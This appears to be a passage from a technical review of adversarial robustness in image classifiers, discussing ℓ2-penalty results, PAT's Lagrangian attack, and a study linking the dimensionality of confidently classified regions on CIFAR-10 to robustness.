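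None of the three benchmarks includes the ℓ2 penalty, so they neither confirm nor contradict the gains that Azizmalayeri and Rohban repeated in their 2023 journal paper. We know of no independent attempt to replicate those gains, though one may exist. In the benchmarks, PAT with its Lagrangian attack can have a strong worst-case score and a mediocre average, the opposite of the pattern that would support the ℓ2 penalty's main result. But PAT also uses a different distance, so this is weak evidence about the penalty itself.

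All of these methods remain far from human vision. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real pictures of a class. When the images that a network confidently labels "cat" cover so much of the space of possible images, almost any picture will have one of them very close to it.

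Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust, but even the most robust network had far more of them than real pictures do. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires closing this gap. They measured robustness on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, so it is still unclear whether the same relationship holds for warps and recolourings.
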